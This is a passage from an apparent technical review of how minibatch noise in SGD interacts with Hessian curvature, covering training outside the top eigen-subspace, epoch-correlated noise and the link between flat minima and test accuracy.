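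The noise doesn't always add much to the limit that gradient descent already imposes. Even without noise, the largest eigenvalue must be at most 2/η, which is 20 in these runs. If a network had nine equally steep directions and were flat in all others, this limit would already keep ‖H‖ at or below 60, under the limit of 80 from perfectly aligned noise. With k equally steep directions, the noise condition is stricter only if B/μ₀ is below 4k, which requires small batches or many steep directions.

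Under cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks too, so tr(HC) scales roughly as ε³. In the two-class calculation, it falls about 900-fold when ε drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Zhu and colleagues saw tr(HC) fall by a factor of about 10⁷ late in their Fashion-MNIST run and concluded that SGD had reached minima it could hardly leave. But a 200-fold drop in ε would produce a similar fall even if SGD stayed in the same valley.

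### Training outside the leading subspace

Aligned noise also changes which part of each update reduces the loss. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) found in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* that learning does not happen mostly within the span of the top K Hessian eigenvectors. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) had suggested that it might, after reporting that the gradient soon lies mostly within that span.

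In one set of experiments, an MLP was trained on 5,000 MNIST images, a CNN on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small Transformer on 1,000 SST-2 sentences, all with squared error and a batch size of 50. Once more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the subspace of the Hessian's top eigenvectors, keeping only the part of each update inside that subspace made the loss stop falling and slowly rise. Removing that part and keeping the small remainder let the loss fall as fast as before. The first result also held with cross-entropy, and with VGG11 and ResNet8.

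Minibatch noise keeps the gradient mostly in the Hessian's top subspace. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate, the gradient left that subspace almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. Their toy model shows why. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and one minibatch adds 100xy while the other subtracts it. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the noise points entirely along the steep x direction, but only moving along y reduces the loss. The noise keeps pushing x slightly off the floor, and updates along x only undo this. Because the slope along x is so steep, even a tiny displacement produces a large gradient. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which is 99.9% along x.

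The switch in updates came when training accuracy was only about 53% for the CNN and 69% for the Transformer, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about fitted classifiers. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) studies the same question for quadratic losses with arbitrary noise, including how the step size and the noise in each eigendirection control the gradient's alignment.

Later experiments gave mostly similar results. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the part of the update in the top subspace separately from the rest, and found that the top part mainly affects stability while the rest sets the training speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training without the top subspace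 from the first step often matched or beat SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

Noise in the top subspace may still affect which minimum SGD reaches. In Song and colleagues' MLP, updates confined to the top subspace lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and updates with the top-subspace component removed raised it faster than ordinary SGD did. This supports the second claim, that aligned noise favours flatter regions, even though that noise doesn't help reduce the loss.

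### Noise that cancels over an epoch

The escape measure treats the noise at each step as independent, but most training code goes through the whole dataset once per epoch. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) derive the resulting correlation in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*. If the weights barely move during an epoch of M batches, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise sums to zero over the epoch. Any two steps in the same epoch therefore have a noise correlation of −1/(M − 1).

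With 1,000 batches per epoch, the noise in any two batches of the same epoch has a correlation of only about −0.001, but these correlations add up to cancel the noise completely over the epoch. In steep directions, the gradient undoes each push from the noise well within an epoch, so the noise acts as if it were independent. In flat directions, a push lasts longer than an epoch, and later pushes cancel it. The crossover occurs at a curvature of 3(1 − β)/(ηM), where η is the learning rate, M is the number of batches per epoch, and β is the momentum parameter, which sets how much of each update carries over to the next.

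Kühn and Rosenow tested this by training a LeNet, a small CNN with about 137,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy, using cross-entropy and a small weight penalty. They then tracked the weights for another 20 epochs along the 5,000 most curved directions. With their settings, the crossover is at a curvature of about 0.43. Above it, the variance of the weights was roughly the same in every direction, as independent noise proportional to H would produce. Below it, the variance shrank with the curvature. Using a quadratic model of the loss, not measured losses, they calculated that this smaller variance reduces the expected fluctuation of the loss by 62% compared with equal variance in every direction.

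Kühn and Rosenow's data also give an independent estimate of γ. The variance of the weight updates along an eigenvector should be proportional to the noise variance, and it grew as the curvature to the power 1.07. Zhang and colleagues found a similar exponent, 1.08 to 1.10, for CNNs on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. The agreement is encouraging because Kühn and Rosenow covered the whole network instead of one layer.

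The cancellation barely changes the first few steps away from a minimum, so it hardly affects the short-time escape measure. But it limits how far noise can carry the weights along a valley floor over many epochs, which could slow any drift towards flatter parts of the valley.

### From flat minima to test accuracy

The third claim depends on how one measures flatness. If a classifier's margin is w₁w₂, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions on every input, but the Gauss–Newton curvature is 50 times as large at the second point. Some flatness measures correct for such rescaling, but neither ‖H‖ nor the trace of H does. These two measures can also give different results. When Wu and colleagues made their networks larger, ‖H‖ stayed nearly constant while the trace rose significantly. They left the link between ‖H‖ and generalisation as an open question.

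Zhu and colleagues' runs support the second and third claims together, because the noise that led to flatter minima also led to better test accuracy. But changing the noise could have improved accuracy in some other way, such as by undoing the network's fit to the random labels.

Song and colleagues found that removing the top subspace from the updates led their MLP to sharper regions when trained on 5,000 MNIST images. On the full MNIST dataset, the same change left test accuracy about as high as with SGD. They call this result preliminary, and MNIST may be too easy to reveal a difference. Kühn and Rosenow cite work in which full-batch gradient descent, with minor adjustments, generalised about as well as SGD, so minibatch noise may not be necessary for good test accuracy.

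The flatter directions also hold much of what a fitted network has learned. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of their LeNet's weight vector that lay along the 35 most curved directions, test accuracy fell only from 63% to 54%. It was still 44% after they removed the part along the top 5,000, and fell to chance (10%) only after about 7,000.
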